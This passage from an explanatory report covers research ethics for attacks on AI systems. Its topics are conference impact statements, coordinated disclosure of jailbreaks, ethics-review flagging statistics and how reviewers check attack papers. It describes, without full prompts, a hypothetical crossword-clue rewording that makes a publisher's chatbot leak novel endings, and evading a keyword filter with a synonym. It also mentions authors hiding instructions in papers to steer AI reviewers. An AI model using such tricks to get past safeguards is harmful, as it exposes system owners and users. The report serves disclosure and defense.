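Both studies cover every topic at NeurIPS, but *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) focuses on attacks and defenses. Four researchers searched the titles of papers accepted in 2020 for strings such as "adversar", "robust", "poison" and "attack", and found 154 matches. They inspected these by hand and kept 91 papers about attacks that interfere with how a model works, or about defenses against such attacks, excluding attacks on the privacy of training data. Three of the 91 had no impact statement.

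All four researchers coded the 16 papers that NeurIPS selected as spotlights, a distinction for papers with high review scores. Two of them coded each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion but do not report how often they disagreed.

| What the statement did | Statements (out of 88) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly restated conclusions or future work | 58 | 66% |
| Named any negative impact | 45 | 51% |
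| Named a security harm | 23 | 26% |
| Named another harm to society | 13 | 15% |
| Discussed limitations of the paper | 22 | 25% |
| Gave an example of how someone might use the work | 36 | 41% |
| Cited other work | 28 | 32% |
| Discussed the ethics of carrying out the research | 5 | 6% |

Only about a quarter of the statements raised any security harm, most often that an adversary might use the published attack. That is strikingly few for a field that exists because of attackers, but the share could be considerably higher among attack papers alone. The researchers did not count those separately, and many of the 88 papers are on defenses, where the risk of misuse is smaller.

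*Adversarial for Good?* focuses most on what authors took for granted. In 62 statements, authors treated resistance to attack as good whatever the system was for; in 11, they clearly did not. They treated attackers as bad and defenders as good in 38 statements, rejected that view in 8, and didn't write enough to tell in 42. The paper argues that these assumptions keep the field from developing attacks that protect people, such as ways to avoid identification by facial recognition.

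The counts are weaker evidence about values than about content. The researchers devised these two categories after reading most of the spotlight papers and then counted the same papers, which may have raised the totals slightly. A short paragraph written for a conference is also a poor guide to what someone believes. Still, the objection matters when considering who could use an attack. Burglars and peaceful protesters may both exploit a flaw in a facial-recognition system, and fixing the flaw stops both groups. An author who assumes that every attacker is a criminal will overlook the loss to the protesters.

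Once the statement became optional, most authors dropped it. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the NeurIPS 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. A reading of a dozen of the 1,566 other papers found no missed discussions, but that sample is so small that the search could have missed a discussion in as many as a fifth of them. The true share would then be nearer to a half, still far below the 90% who wrote something in 2020.

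Liu and colleagues then coded a random sample of 231 of the statements. Authors mentioned malicious users in 33 (14%), proposed a way to reduce a harm in 26 (11%), and had carried one out in only five (2%). NeurIPS had asked specifically about negative impacts, but 84 statements (36%) covered benefits as well as harms, or only benefits. Authors often passed responsibility to practitioners, to their whole subfield or to future work. In attack papers, they do this by hoping that others will now develop defenses.

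None of these four studies reports how often authors had warned the owner of a vulnerable system, possibly because many attacks in 2020 and 2021 targeted research models that nobody was selling. Because of that focus, the studies also provide little evidence about jailbreak papers, whose targets are often products with millions of users.

### Telling the owner of a vulnerable system

Coordinated disclosure means telling the owner of a vulnerable system about a flaw, and allowing time to fix it, before publishing. The most detailed rules for conference authors come from computer security. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, explains that criminals can use a flaw if researchers publish it before anyone has fixed it. But if researchers keep quiet, criminals may find the flaw independently while the owner still doesn't know about it. USENIX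 therefore expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, unless they can show that waiting is better for the people affected. It may reject a paper if its authors did not report the flaw before submission and give no convincing reason.

To disclose an attack on an AI system, the team first records the exact version of the system, the date, the settings and enough examples for someone else to see the failure. The team sends this record to the system's owner, asks for confirmation and tries to agree on a publication date. When the owner reports a fix, the team runs the attack again. This step is easy to skip, but an update can make a model worse, as Evertz and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The owner may also block only the prompts in the report and leave the method intact, so the team should test new prompts too.

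It can be hard to decide whom to tell about an attack. The publisher in the example may have built its chatbot on another company's model. In that case, the team should tell both companies, because the publisher can remove the endings from its files or add a filter, but only the model's developer can retrain the model. If the attack works on models from six developers, warning only one leaves the other five's customers exposed. For widespread flaws, USENIX suggests going through an organization that coordinates disclosure, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), instead of or as well as contacting each company.

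USENIX does not set a waiting period. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often wait 90 days before publishing, but the right wait for an AI system depends on the fix. A company can add a filter in days, while retraining a model takes longer. If people have already downloaded the model, waiting does not protect their copies. A warning still lets the developer improve the next version and companies using the current one add their own filters.

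A conference's schedule and confidentiality rules determine when a team has to notify a company about an attack. ICML's 2026 cycle took 92 days from submission to decision, and papers stayed confidential throughout. A team that notified the company on the day it submitted could therefore have given it 90 days before the decision, provided the team posted no preprint. At ICLR, the public can read submissions during review, so the team has to wait before submitting. To give the company 90 days before ICLR's deadline of 25 September 2026, the team would have had to notify it by 27 June.

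Authors also have to decide before they submit what to withhold. ICML publishes the original submissions of accepted papers, so a dangerous prompt that authors remove after acceptance will still become public. USENIX normally requires authors to share code and data with reviewers at submission, but lets them hold back attack tools until defenses are in place if they explain why. Authors whose papers were accepted in the first of its two 2026 cycles could also ask for an embargo, which would delay publication from soon after the January deadline for final versions until the conference opened on 12 August.

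Authors can disclose an attack without breaking anonymous review. USENIX explicitly allows them to notify companies, or even the public, while the paper is under review. The paper can give the date of the report and the company's response without naming the authors. A reviewer who works for that company and handled the report could identify them, but USENIX's conflict-of-interest rules bar anyone from reviewing a paper if earlier conversations about the work let them identify its authors.

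### Compulsory ethics sections at security conferences

USENIX Security requires far more than any of the three machine-learning conferences. Every paper in 2026 must have an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs may desk-reject a paper if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors must list everyone the research or its publication might affect, the possible harms, and what they did to reduce them. They must also state which harms remain, and justify doing the research and publishing it as separate decisions. USENIX also reminds them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

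Some of the guidance applies closely to red teaming. Researchers who test a live service should consider the cost to its owner and the effect on other users, and weigh the risks before breaking its terms of service. They should also explain how they protected team members from disturbing material. Papers on attacking or defending machine learning must include a threat model that covers the attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. The NeurIPS and ICML review forms lack this requirement.

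*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can help researchers who don't know where to start. It lists the people a study might affect, including users, system operators, the research team itself and adversaries who might exploit the results. In one worked example, Davis, Chen and colleagues consider their own tool for finding flaws in the networking software of small connected devices. They identify two risks: criminals could exploit the flaws described in the paper before the makers fix them, and they could run the tool on other software to find new ones. The same two risks arise when a jailbreak paper releases both successful prompts and a program for generating more, and making models resist the published prompts removes only the first.

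*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences. Research ethics first appeared in the 2013 USENIX Security call, in a single sentence. From 2022, conferences introduced committees to examine ethically doubtful papers, after an outcry over a study in which researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system. USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, but the other three conferences have not. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle under the new rule, mainly for missing sections, though this figure presumably counts only desk rejections.

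Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers, on every security topic, published at the same four conferences in 2024, just before that rule. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%), a dedicated ethics section in 270, and discussion elsewhere in the paper in 45. Most of the 839 were theoretical, or proposed designs or tools, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or studies of people, so it was reasonable for some of them not to discuss ethics.

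Authors wrote most readily about concrete steps. Vulnerability disclosure came up in 257 papers. Among papers on studies with people, all but 17 mentioned approval by an ethics board, the kind of committee universities use to protect research participants. Such approval is of little use in judging an attack paper, because these boards are often not equipped to assess security research and may decline to review a project without human participants. USENIX therefore does not accept their approval as a substitute for authors' own analysis.

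The evidence on whether papers weigh harms against benefits is less clear. The abstract by Sri Ramulu and colleagues reports a lack of such discussion, but their results count it in 159 papers, more than any other ethical consideration drawn from the Menlo Report, a widely used set of principles for computing research. Both can be true, because the 159 papers are half of those that discussed ethics but only 14% of the total, and they include papers that merely said the benefits outweighed the harms or that the research harmed nobody. The formulaic paragraph about the publisher's chatbot would probably have been counted. Sri Ramulu and colleagues add that they could rarely determine authors' deeper reasoning from the published text.

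### Reflection or formula

Supporters of compulsory statements argue that the authors who most need to think about harm are the least likely to do it unprompted. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 people, one of whom said the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect. One who submitted to USENIX Security in 2025 reported thinking more about ethics than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for later papers.

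Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe further benefits of impact statements. Researchers understand the technical limits of their work and may foresee a problem years before regulators do. If many of them name the same risk, policymakers learn that experts take it seriously. Even a weak statement can prompt an outsider to investigate.

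They also describe how the rule can backfire. Authors may treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end, and readers may feel falsely reassured by a paragraph that leaves out the main danger. A case from nanoscience supports the worry. When a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Applicants later said they had felt they lacked the expertise. Those who engaged more seriously had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

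The NeurIPS experience was similar. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% had sought outside help, and some supporters of the rule valued the thinking that went into a statement more than the text. At USENIX, two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

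These 20 interviews show what can happen but not how often, because the sample is small and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part. One of the four researchers, Ben Stock, is a program co-chair of USENIX Security 2026, though a doctoral researcher conducted the interviews without the project leader. Several interviewees wanted a checklist like the one NeurIPS adopted after its experiment with compulsory statements.

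No study has compared the quality of reasoning in similar papers with and without a compulsory statement. The share of NeurIPS papers with a statement fell from 90% to 33% when statements were no longer compulsory, which shows that the requirement led researchers to write them. But most of the statements that disappeared may have had little content. Length is also a worse sign of effort than it was in 2020, because a language model can now write a plausible page in seconds.

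The design of the question probably matters more than whether it is compulsory. Authors can answer "Could your work cause harm?" with boilerplate more easily than "Whom did you notify, on what date, and what did they do?" To answer the second question, an author who has notified nobody must admit it or lie. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors seemed to write their impact statements when the research was nearly finished, too late to change it. A disclosure rule like the one at USENIX is better timed because it forces authors to act before they submit, while the company can still fix the flaw.

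## Flagging a paper for ethics review

A reviewer can flag a paper for a separate ethics assessment by ticking a box on the review form. The reviewer may do this after finding the paper's discussion of misuse inadequate, or suspecting that the research itself harmed someone. For example, a reviewer might flag an attack paper because it prints working prompts, or because its authors attacked a live product without warning the company that runs it.

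### How NeurIPS handles a flag

Both reviewers and area chairs at NeurIPS can flag a paper for ethics review. On the 2026 form, reviewers can tick a box for a clear major concern, or choose from eight areas in which they want an expert's opinion. "Safety and security" fits most attack papers. An attack that gets a model to impersonate people could also come under "deception and harassment". The other areas cover matters such as consent, data quality, discrimination and surveillance.

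NeurIPS intends ethics review for cases where the reviewer is unsure. A reviewer who sees a clear problem should take it to the area chair instead. The handbook's examples of clear problems include a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The committee can ask for the discussion in the final version, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere, as with any other fixable weakness. An attack paper that merely lacks a paragraph on misuse should therefore not go to the ethics reviewers.

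Suppose the detective-novel team describes its attack on the publisher's chatbot but doesn't say whether the publisher knows about it. A reviewer can ask. If the team replies that it has told nobody and the chatbot is still leaking endings, the reviewer has good reason to flag the paper, because under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the owner's disclosure procedures.

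NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a major ethical concern not to lower their score for it before the ethics review. A flag is supposed to mean that the concern would justify rejection if it proved correct, and the reviewer should wait to find out whether it does. After the review, ethics can count toward the score. The descriptions of the two lowest overall scores both mention incompletely addressed ethical considerations.

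In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, either between 6 and 20 July or in an emergency period that ran until 13 August. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) ask ethics reviewers to assess whether the flagged concern is valid, whether the flagging reviewer missed others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. They may conclude that there is no problem, which is expected for some papers. They can also suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as adding a filter or restricting access to the prompts.

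Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. Their comments go to the other reviewers, the area chair and the authors, who can reply. The program committee decides whether to accept the paper, and in extreme cases the program chairs may reject it on ethical grounds however good the science is. According to the 2026 call, authors in past cases received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

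NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning how the committee handled a particular attack paper.

### ICML and ICLR

ICML asks a reviewer who flags a paper to give a detailed explanation and select the expertise that the ethics reviewer should have. The categories in ICML's *Research Ethics* fit attack papers poorly. The example under "privacy and security" is about personal data, and the one under "inappropriate potential applications" is about subjects such as weapons. A reviewer worried about a jailbreak has to apply one of these loosely or tick "other", and a poor choice could send the paper to an ethics reviewer who specializes in areas such as consent and knows little about security.

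Integrity problems such as plagiarism skip ethics review and go straight to ICML's program chairs. These problems include prompt injection, which here means authors hiding instructions in their own submission to manipulate an AI reviewer. A paper that studies prompt injection as an attack does not belong in this category.

ICLR's 2026 reviewers had to complete a short ethics report on every paper, saying whether it might violate ICLR's code of ethics and, if so, why. They could raise concerns until 26 November 2025, about two weeks after the reviews came out. The area chair then worked with the program chairs and an ethics board to settle each case.

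ICLR's code of ethics dates from 2020 and is fairly general. ICLR expects researchers to tell the appropriate parties, including anyone who may deploy a system, about its potential problems. It reserves the right to reject a paper at any point for violating the code. For the 2027 cycle, ICLR lists "potentially harmful insights" among the topics for its optional ethics statement.

At ICLR, unlike at other conferences, anyone who logs in can comment under their own name during the public discussion, so an employee of a company whose chatbot was attacked in a paper could object there. Ethics flags also appear in the public reviews. Using these reviews, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

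### What happened at NeurIPS 2021

The most detailed public account of ethics review at a machine-learning conference is *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). It reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, though elsewhere it gives the number as 264. The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers. An algorithm assigned two of them to each flagged paper, matching their expertise to the concern while keeping the heaviest workload as low as possible. Of the flagged papers, 202 received two ethics reviews, 48 received one and 14 received none.

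The expertise of the 105 ethics reviewers did not match the flags very well. Discrimination, bias and fairness could be assessed by 92 of them, but reviewers flagged only 34 papers for those issues. Reviewers flagged 51 papers for privacy and security, which 34 ethics reviewers could assess. The form also gave consent as its example of a privacy and security issue, so some of those 34 ethics reviewers may have known little about attacks on software.

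Ethics reviewers most often recommended only that authors discuss the problem in the paper or be more explicit about limitations. Sometimes they asked for more experiments, a different dataset or restrictions on who could get the code. The program chairs made acceptance conditional on such changes for eight papers, and eventually accepted all eight.

The program chairs and ethics chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because they concluded that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. With more time, it might have become a ninth conditional acceptance. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

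Most recommendations were not binding. Liu and colleagues point out that NeurIPS checked whether authors had followed the ethics reviewers' advice only when acceptance was conditional. The conference accepted 16% of the flagged papers, or about 42, including about 34 with no ethical conditions. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

Bengio and colleagues list the most common types of ethical issue that the process uncovered. One, which directly concerns attack papers, was attacking publicly deployed systems without adequately informing those responsible before publication. The post doesn't give the number of papers with this issue.

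Reviewers can usually detect this problem only from what the authors write. Reviewers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues about ethics in computer security said they depended heavily on authors' explanations and often asked for more information during the rebuttal. One had rejected papers that explained the ethical details poorly. A team that warned the company but forgot to mention it may therefore get the same flag as a team that warned nobody, though the first team can clear up the problem by stating in its rebuttal when it warned the company.

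### Would another committee flag the same paper?

Of the papers flagged in 2021, 97% had a flag from just one reviewer, and eight had flags from more than one. A lone flag may still be right, since the reviewer who raised it may have expertise that the others lack.

The 882 papers that NeurIPS sent to two independent committees that year provide a better test of reliability. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

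| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If both committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) ≈ 0.6 papers

The actual overlap was about five times as large. Random flagging would produce three or more papers flagged by both committees only about 2% of the time, so the papers' content probably does influence flagging, but only weakly. The committees agreed on 95.6% of papers, almost entirely because neither flagged most of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

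If one committee flagged a paper, the other had about a 13% chance of flagging it too, compared with about 2% if the first had not flagged it. If attack papers are typical, a flagged attack paper that goes unchanged to a new committee also has about a 13% chance of another flag. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 3% to 34%) because only three papers received flags from both committees.

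The 13% rate may not hold for attack papers. A second flag would be much more likely if reviewers widely agree that attacking a live product without warning is wrong, but it could be less likely if the first flag came from one reviewer who dislikes all attack research. The public data do not separate these cases. Still, authors should not treat the absence of a flag as approval, because the data show that another committee might well have raised one.

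The ethics reviewers agreed with one another more than the committees did. Among papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer found no ethical issue in 61%, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did find one. Both therefore found no issue in about 35% of papers, both found one in 39%, and they disagreed on 26%, for a kappa of about 0.49. The comparison with the committees is rough because the ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers and took part in a shared discussion. Still, it suggests that the process is less reliable at choosing papers for ethics review than at assessing them.

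The ethics reviewers found it harder to agree on whether authors had dealt with an issue, and they split on this in about 35% of papers. For an attack paper, they might agree that the prompts are dangerous but disagree over whether withholding half of them is enough.

Bengio and colleagues report that some reviewers wrongly flagged papers because they didn't like them, for instance because the results were badly presented. Others failed to flag papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons, or that generated faces and voices. The program chairs found some of these by searching for keywords late in the process. They do not mention a similar search for attacks on commercial products, though product names would be easy to search for.

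Reviewers also flag many papers without giving a reason. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) describes this as the usual pattern in false flags at ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences. It adds that a sensitive topic with potential dual use does not automatically need a full ethics review, and warns that excessive flagging could delay valuable research. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should not flag a paper merely because it describes an attack. The flag should identify a particular danger or something the authors failed to do.

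### NeurIPS figures for other years

NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020 on a much smaller scale. The computer-science blog Computational Complexity (2021) quotes the organizers as saying that a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers that had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020). Liu and colleagues write that such rejections were not yet possible, but the call for papers allowed them.

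In 2020, NeurIPS ethics reviewers saw only papers that were likely to be accepted, while in 2021 they saw every flagged paper, including many that the conference would have rejected anyway. The fall from four ethical rejections to one therefore does not mean that NeurIPS became more lenient.

The table gives the published counts for four years. "Datasets" refers to the separate datasets and benchmarks track.

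| Year | Main-track papers flagged | Datasets papers flagged | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 with strong technical reviews | No separate figure | 4 rejections |
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 10 | Main track: 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection; datasets: 1 rejection, partly on ethical grounds |
| 2022 | 419 or 362 of 10,411 | 81 or 112 of 447 | Datasets: 31 papers with confirmed issues, 4 of them severe |
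| 2023 | 395 of 12,345 | 107 of 976 | None |

Two official reports give different numbers of flagged papers for NeurIPS 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 without explaining the change. Removing mistaken flags cannot account for all of it, since the datasets number rose. The main-track flag rate was therefore either 4.0% or 3.5% in 2022, depending on the report, and fell to 3.2% in 2023.

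Many of the 2022 flags were useless. For 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers, the reviewer had not selected any type of concern, and the form had no space for an explanation. The ethics chairs checked these 115 papers by hand and found no apparent issue in 103 of them. The datasets track produced more real cases. Of its 31 papers with confirmed issues, two had minor issues and 25 had serious ones. The ethics chairs advised the track to reject the other four or accept them only on conditions.

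In 2023, main-track reviewers had to select at least one area of concern. The percentages in that year's report are wrong because the report divides the 2023 counts by 362, the 2022 total, instead of 395. For example, reviewers flagged 122 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, which is 31% of the total, not the published 34%.

The counts are safer to use, but they do not show that ethical problems grew. Flags for privacy and security rose from 63 to 91, and flags for inappropriate applications rose from 47 to 76. Some of the increase probably came from the new rule, because reviewers in 2022 had left the area blank on 80 papers and answered "I don't know" on 38. NeurIPS did not report attack papers separately, and neither category is a count of them.

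### How ICLR sorted its flags

In 2023, according to ICLR, its five program chairs screened 190 flagged papers before any ethics expert saw them. They handled plagiarism cases themselves and sent cases with offensive language to an ethics committee. They also kept papers on methods with potential ethical biases, such as large language models, if nobody had deployed the system and there was no immediate harm.

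No rule dealt specifically with attacks. If the chairs treated attacks like other research on language models, they would usually have handled a jailbreak of a laboratory model themselves, but would have sent one that worked on a commercial chatbot to the committee. A paper that printed a model's abusive replies could have gone to the committee for its language alone.

The ethics committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. ICLR accepted five on the condition that their authors first address the committee's concerns. It either accepted the rest after their authors clarified matters or rejected them on technical grounds.

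CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a forum post by someone who attended the organizers' public meeting, lists "attack methods without mitigation" among the concerns reviewers raised, along with potential misuse and the legality of data. Many flags came with no details. After the organizers sorted the cases, the largest group, with 38, concerned the legality of data. The organizers also found some false positives and reported that language models had written some of the ethics reviews.

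The post is a second-hand summary. It shows that some reviewers considered it an ethical problem to present an attack without a mitigation, but not how many did or whether the organizers agreed.

### Do flags lead to rejection?

NeurIPS 2021 accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethics review, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, about 68 flagged papers would have been accepted instead of about 42. Only one paper was officially rejected on ethical grounds, which explains very little of this gap.

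Withdrawals don't explain the gap in acceptance rates either. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. Leaving out withdrawn papers raises the acceptance rates to about 23% for flagged papers and 32% for all submissions, still a gap of nearly ten points.

A more likely explanation is that weak papers attract more flags. Some reviewers flagged papers that presented their results badly and would have got low scores anyway. Careless work can also cause both problems at once. If an attack paper does not say which version of a chatbot the team tested, readers cannot reproduce the result or tell whether the company has since fixed the flaw.

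The flag itself may still lower a paper's chance of acceptance. An area chair might use it to decide a close case, or authors might withdraw when they see it. Measuring this would require comparing flagged and unflagged papers that started with similar scores. The duplicated papers offer another comparison, because 39 of them received a flag from only one of the two committees. If flags cause rejections, the committee that raised the flag should have rejected these papers more often than the other did. Bengio and colleagues do not report the result, and 39 papers could reveal only a large effect. Even this comparison would not isolate the flag's effect, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper may both flag it and give it a low score.

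How a conference selects papers for ethics review can also make that review look beneficial. ICLR 2023 prioritized ethics review for flagged papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Papers that received ethics review would therefore tend to have a higher acceptance rate than other flagged papers, even if the ethics review had no effect.

A reviewer can raise an ethical concern without being hostile to the paper. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn. In most cases, only one of the paper's three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or a 5.

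### Should every attack come with a defense?

Mitigation can include withholding prompts, warning a company, or adding a defense, which is a change to the system that stops the attack from working. A reviewer who objects to an attack "without mitigation" may want any of these. The most demanding reviewers want a defense in every attack paper.

Reviewers who flag an attack paper for ethics review have a reasonable case. Publication gives attackers a finished method, while the people who run vulnerable systems may have to build a defense from nothing. The danger is greatest with models that people have already downloaded. The researchers are also well placed to help, since they have spent months learning why the attack works.

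Testing a defense can be useful even when the defense fails. The detective-novel team's filter stopped most leaks but also blocked some ordinary replies, so the publisher knew it had a quick but imperfect remedy. If the filter had stopped only two leaks, the publisher would have known to remove the endings from the chatbot's files immediately.

Developing a good defense can take much longer than finding an attack. If a team has to spend six more months on a defense before it can publish, other companies with similar chatbots will go without a warning during that time, and criminals may find the same attack. Outsiders often can't build the best defense, because only the developer can retrain a commercial model. A strict rule that papers must include a defense would also keep out papers on attacks that nobody knows how to stop, which are the attacks companies most need to know about when deciding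 whether to release a model.

Requiring a defense may also produce a bad one. A team whose attack uses a crossword could block every message containing the word "crossword", report that the attack no longer works, and meet the requirement in an afternoon. An attacker could get past this filter by writing "word puzzle" instead, and a company that trusted it could end up worse off than one that knew it had no defense. To test the defense properly, the team would have to look for new attacks against it, as Carlini and colleagues advised for all defenses in 2019. That is close to a second research project, and both would have to fit into the eight or nine pages that conferences allow.

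None of the three conferences requires a working defense. Under the NeurIPS code, researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities should "recommend or implement" ways to protect against them, so a recommendation can be enough. The 2024 guidelines for ethics reviewers also allow a paper to leave an ethical risk partly unresolved. ICML encourages mitigations but does not require them.

ICLR's code has the strictest wording. Researchers must undo or reduce unintended harm as much as possible, and must make sure that any harm they deliberately build into a system is ethically justified. It is unclear which requirement applies to attack research, where researchers make a system fail on purpose but usually hope to protect its users. Neither requires every attack to come with a defense.

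A reviewer who flags a paper only because it lacks a defense is asking for more than the rules require. The flag is much easier to justify if the attack works on a product people use and the authors have neither warned its owner nor suggested any protection.

Conferences could require authors to test one or two existing defenses, such as a standard output filter, and report the results even if the defenses fail. This would avoid most of the problems with requiring them to propose a defense. Testing takes days instead of months, and it gives authors no reason to invent a weak defense and exaggerate its value. Authors who cannot test any, for instance because they have no access to the product's filters, could say so and name who could.

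Even a sensible request for mitigation may come too late if an ethics reviewer makes it after submission. At the language-processing conference NAACL in 2021, the ethics chairs considered 30 flagged papers that still had a chance of acceptance. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four. They valued the process but wanted to start it earlier. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the program chairs also call ethics review highly valuable, but they found it very difficult to do well during the conference's own review. They argue that as much of it as possible should happen before submission. For an attack on a live product, the review could take place before the team sends its first prompt, while the team can still move the experiment to a private copy or ask the company for permission.

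## Writing reviews and answering them

Ethics reviewers see only the few papers that somebody flags. Three or four ordinary reviewers judge whether an attack works as claimed, and they have little time to do it. At ICLR 2026, each reviewer had an average of five papers and two weeks to review them, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a summary of a *Nature* news story. The senior program chair, Bharath Hariharan, called this load "much higher than what has been done in the past".

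It is uncertain how long a review takes. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three hours, in which case the reviews that ICLR 2027 had collected by early November would have taken about 375,000 hours, or 188 working years. At that rate, a reviewer who writes five reviews does 15 hours of unpaid work on top of a job.

### What three hours allow

A reviewer of an attack paper should start with a five-minute check of whether the attack works on a product people are using and, if so, whether the team has told the product's owner. Failing to tell the owner is the one fault that can hurt people during the review, and waiting for an ethics assessment would take weeks.

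The reviewer next tries to write down the threat model in one sentence, covering what the attacker wants, what access the attacker has and how many tries each request allows. If the main text lacks this information, the review should begin by asking for it, because the reviewer can't judge the experiments without it.

The reviewer then traces the headline success rate back to the model version, the test requests, the number of attempts and the judge. For the detective-novel paper, the reviewer would check how many messages it took to get the 70 endings. The same check on the baseline shows that the paper used one message per novel for the plain question and ten for the crossword clue. A careful reader can find this kind of fault without knowing much about how either attack works.

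Checking the judge takes longer. If the appendix includes responses, the reviewer can read 20 that the judge counted as successes, which might take 20 minutes. This test is coarse, because even if all 20 are real successes, up to about 17% of the judge's successes could be wrong. But it will expose a very bad judge, such as the keyword matching that counted back-translated requests as successful attacks. If half of the counted successes were false, the chance of drawing 20 real ones would be about one in a million.

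The reviewer rereads the abstract and marks every phrase that claims more than the results show. It makes sense to do this last, since an abstract is hard to judge before knowing what the team measured.

A reviewer can't see the attempts that authors made and left out, confirm that the authors warned a company, or easily tell whether they ran a competitor's attack properly. Reviewers used to be unable to rerun the attack either, but the AI agents used by Fang and colleagues rebuilt published attacks in 28 minutes on average. A reviewer with similar tools could try the same on some submissions, though conference rules may not allow it. In 2026, ICML banned language models from some reviews altogether and permitted them in others only for understanding papers and polishing text.

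Comments help most when authors can act on them. If a reviewer writes only "The baselines are weak," the detective-novel team could respond by adding three more rewording tricks, each with one message per novel. A useless answer is much less likely if the reviewer writes, "The plain question got one message per novel and the crossword clue got ten; please report both with ten."

### Finding qualified reviewers

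Reviewers have struggled with this field for years. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) described how he and three colleagues broke 13 published defenses against altered images. All but three of the papers had included an attack designed for their own defense, an improvement on earlier work, but the attacks were too weak, and the defenses failed for much the same reasons as older ones.

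Carlini blamed the difficulty of the evaluations, a shortage of qualified reviewers and poor incentives. Each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who had never evaluated a defense, and some bad papers would get in by luck. Authors had little reason to attack their own defense seriously, since breaking it would leave them with nothing to publish. Carlini also complained that reviewers wanted defenses to work under every threat model, which favored papers with incredible claims over those with modest, correct ones.

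The four specialists took two months to break the 13 defenses, or most of a week per defense. No reviewer can do that in three hours. Attack papers are easier to check in one respect, because a single working example proves that an attack is possible. But they have the same incentive problem, since a team gains little by strengthening its competitors' attacks.

More recent evidence on expertise is indirect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had planted. One planted flaw is weak evidence of how often reviewers miss others, and no evidence about attack papers specifically, but the result is still worrying.

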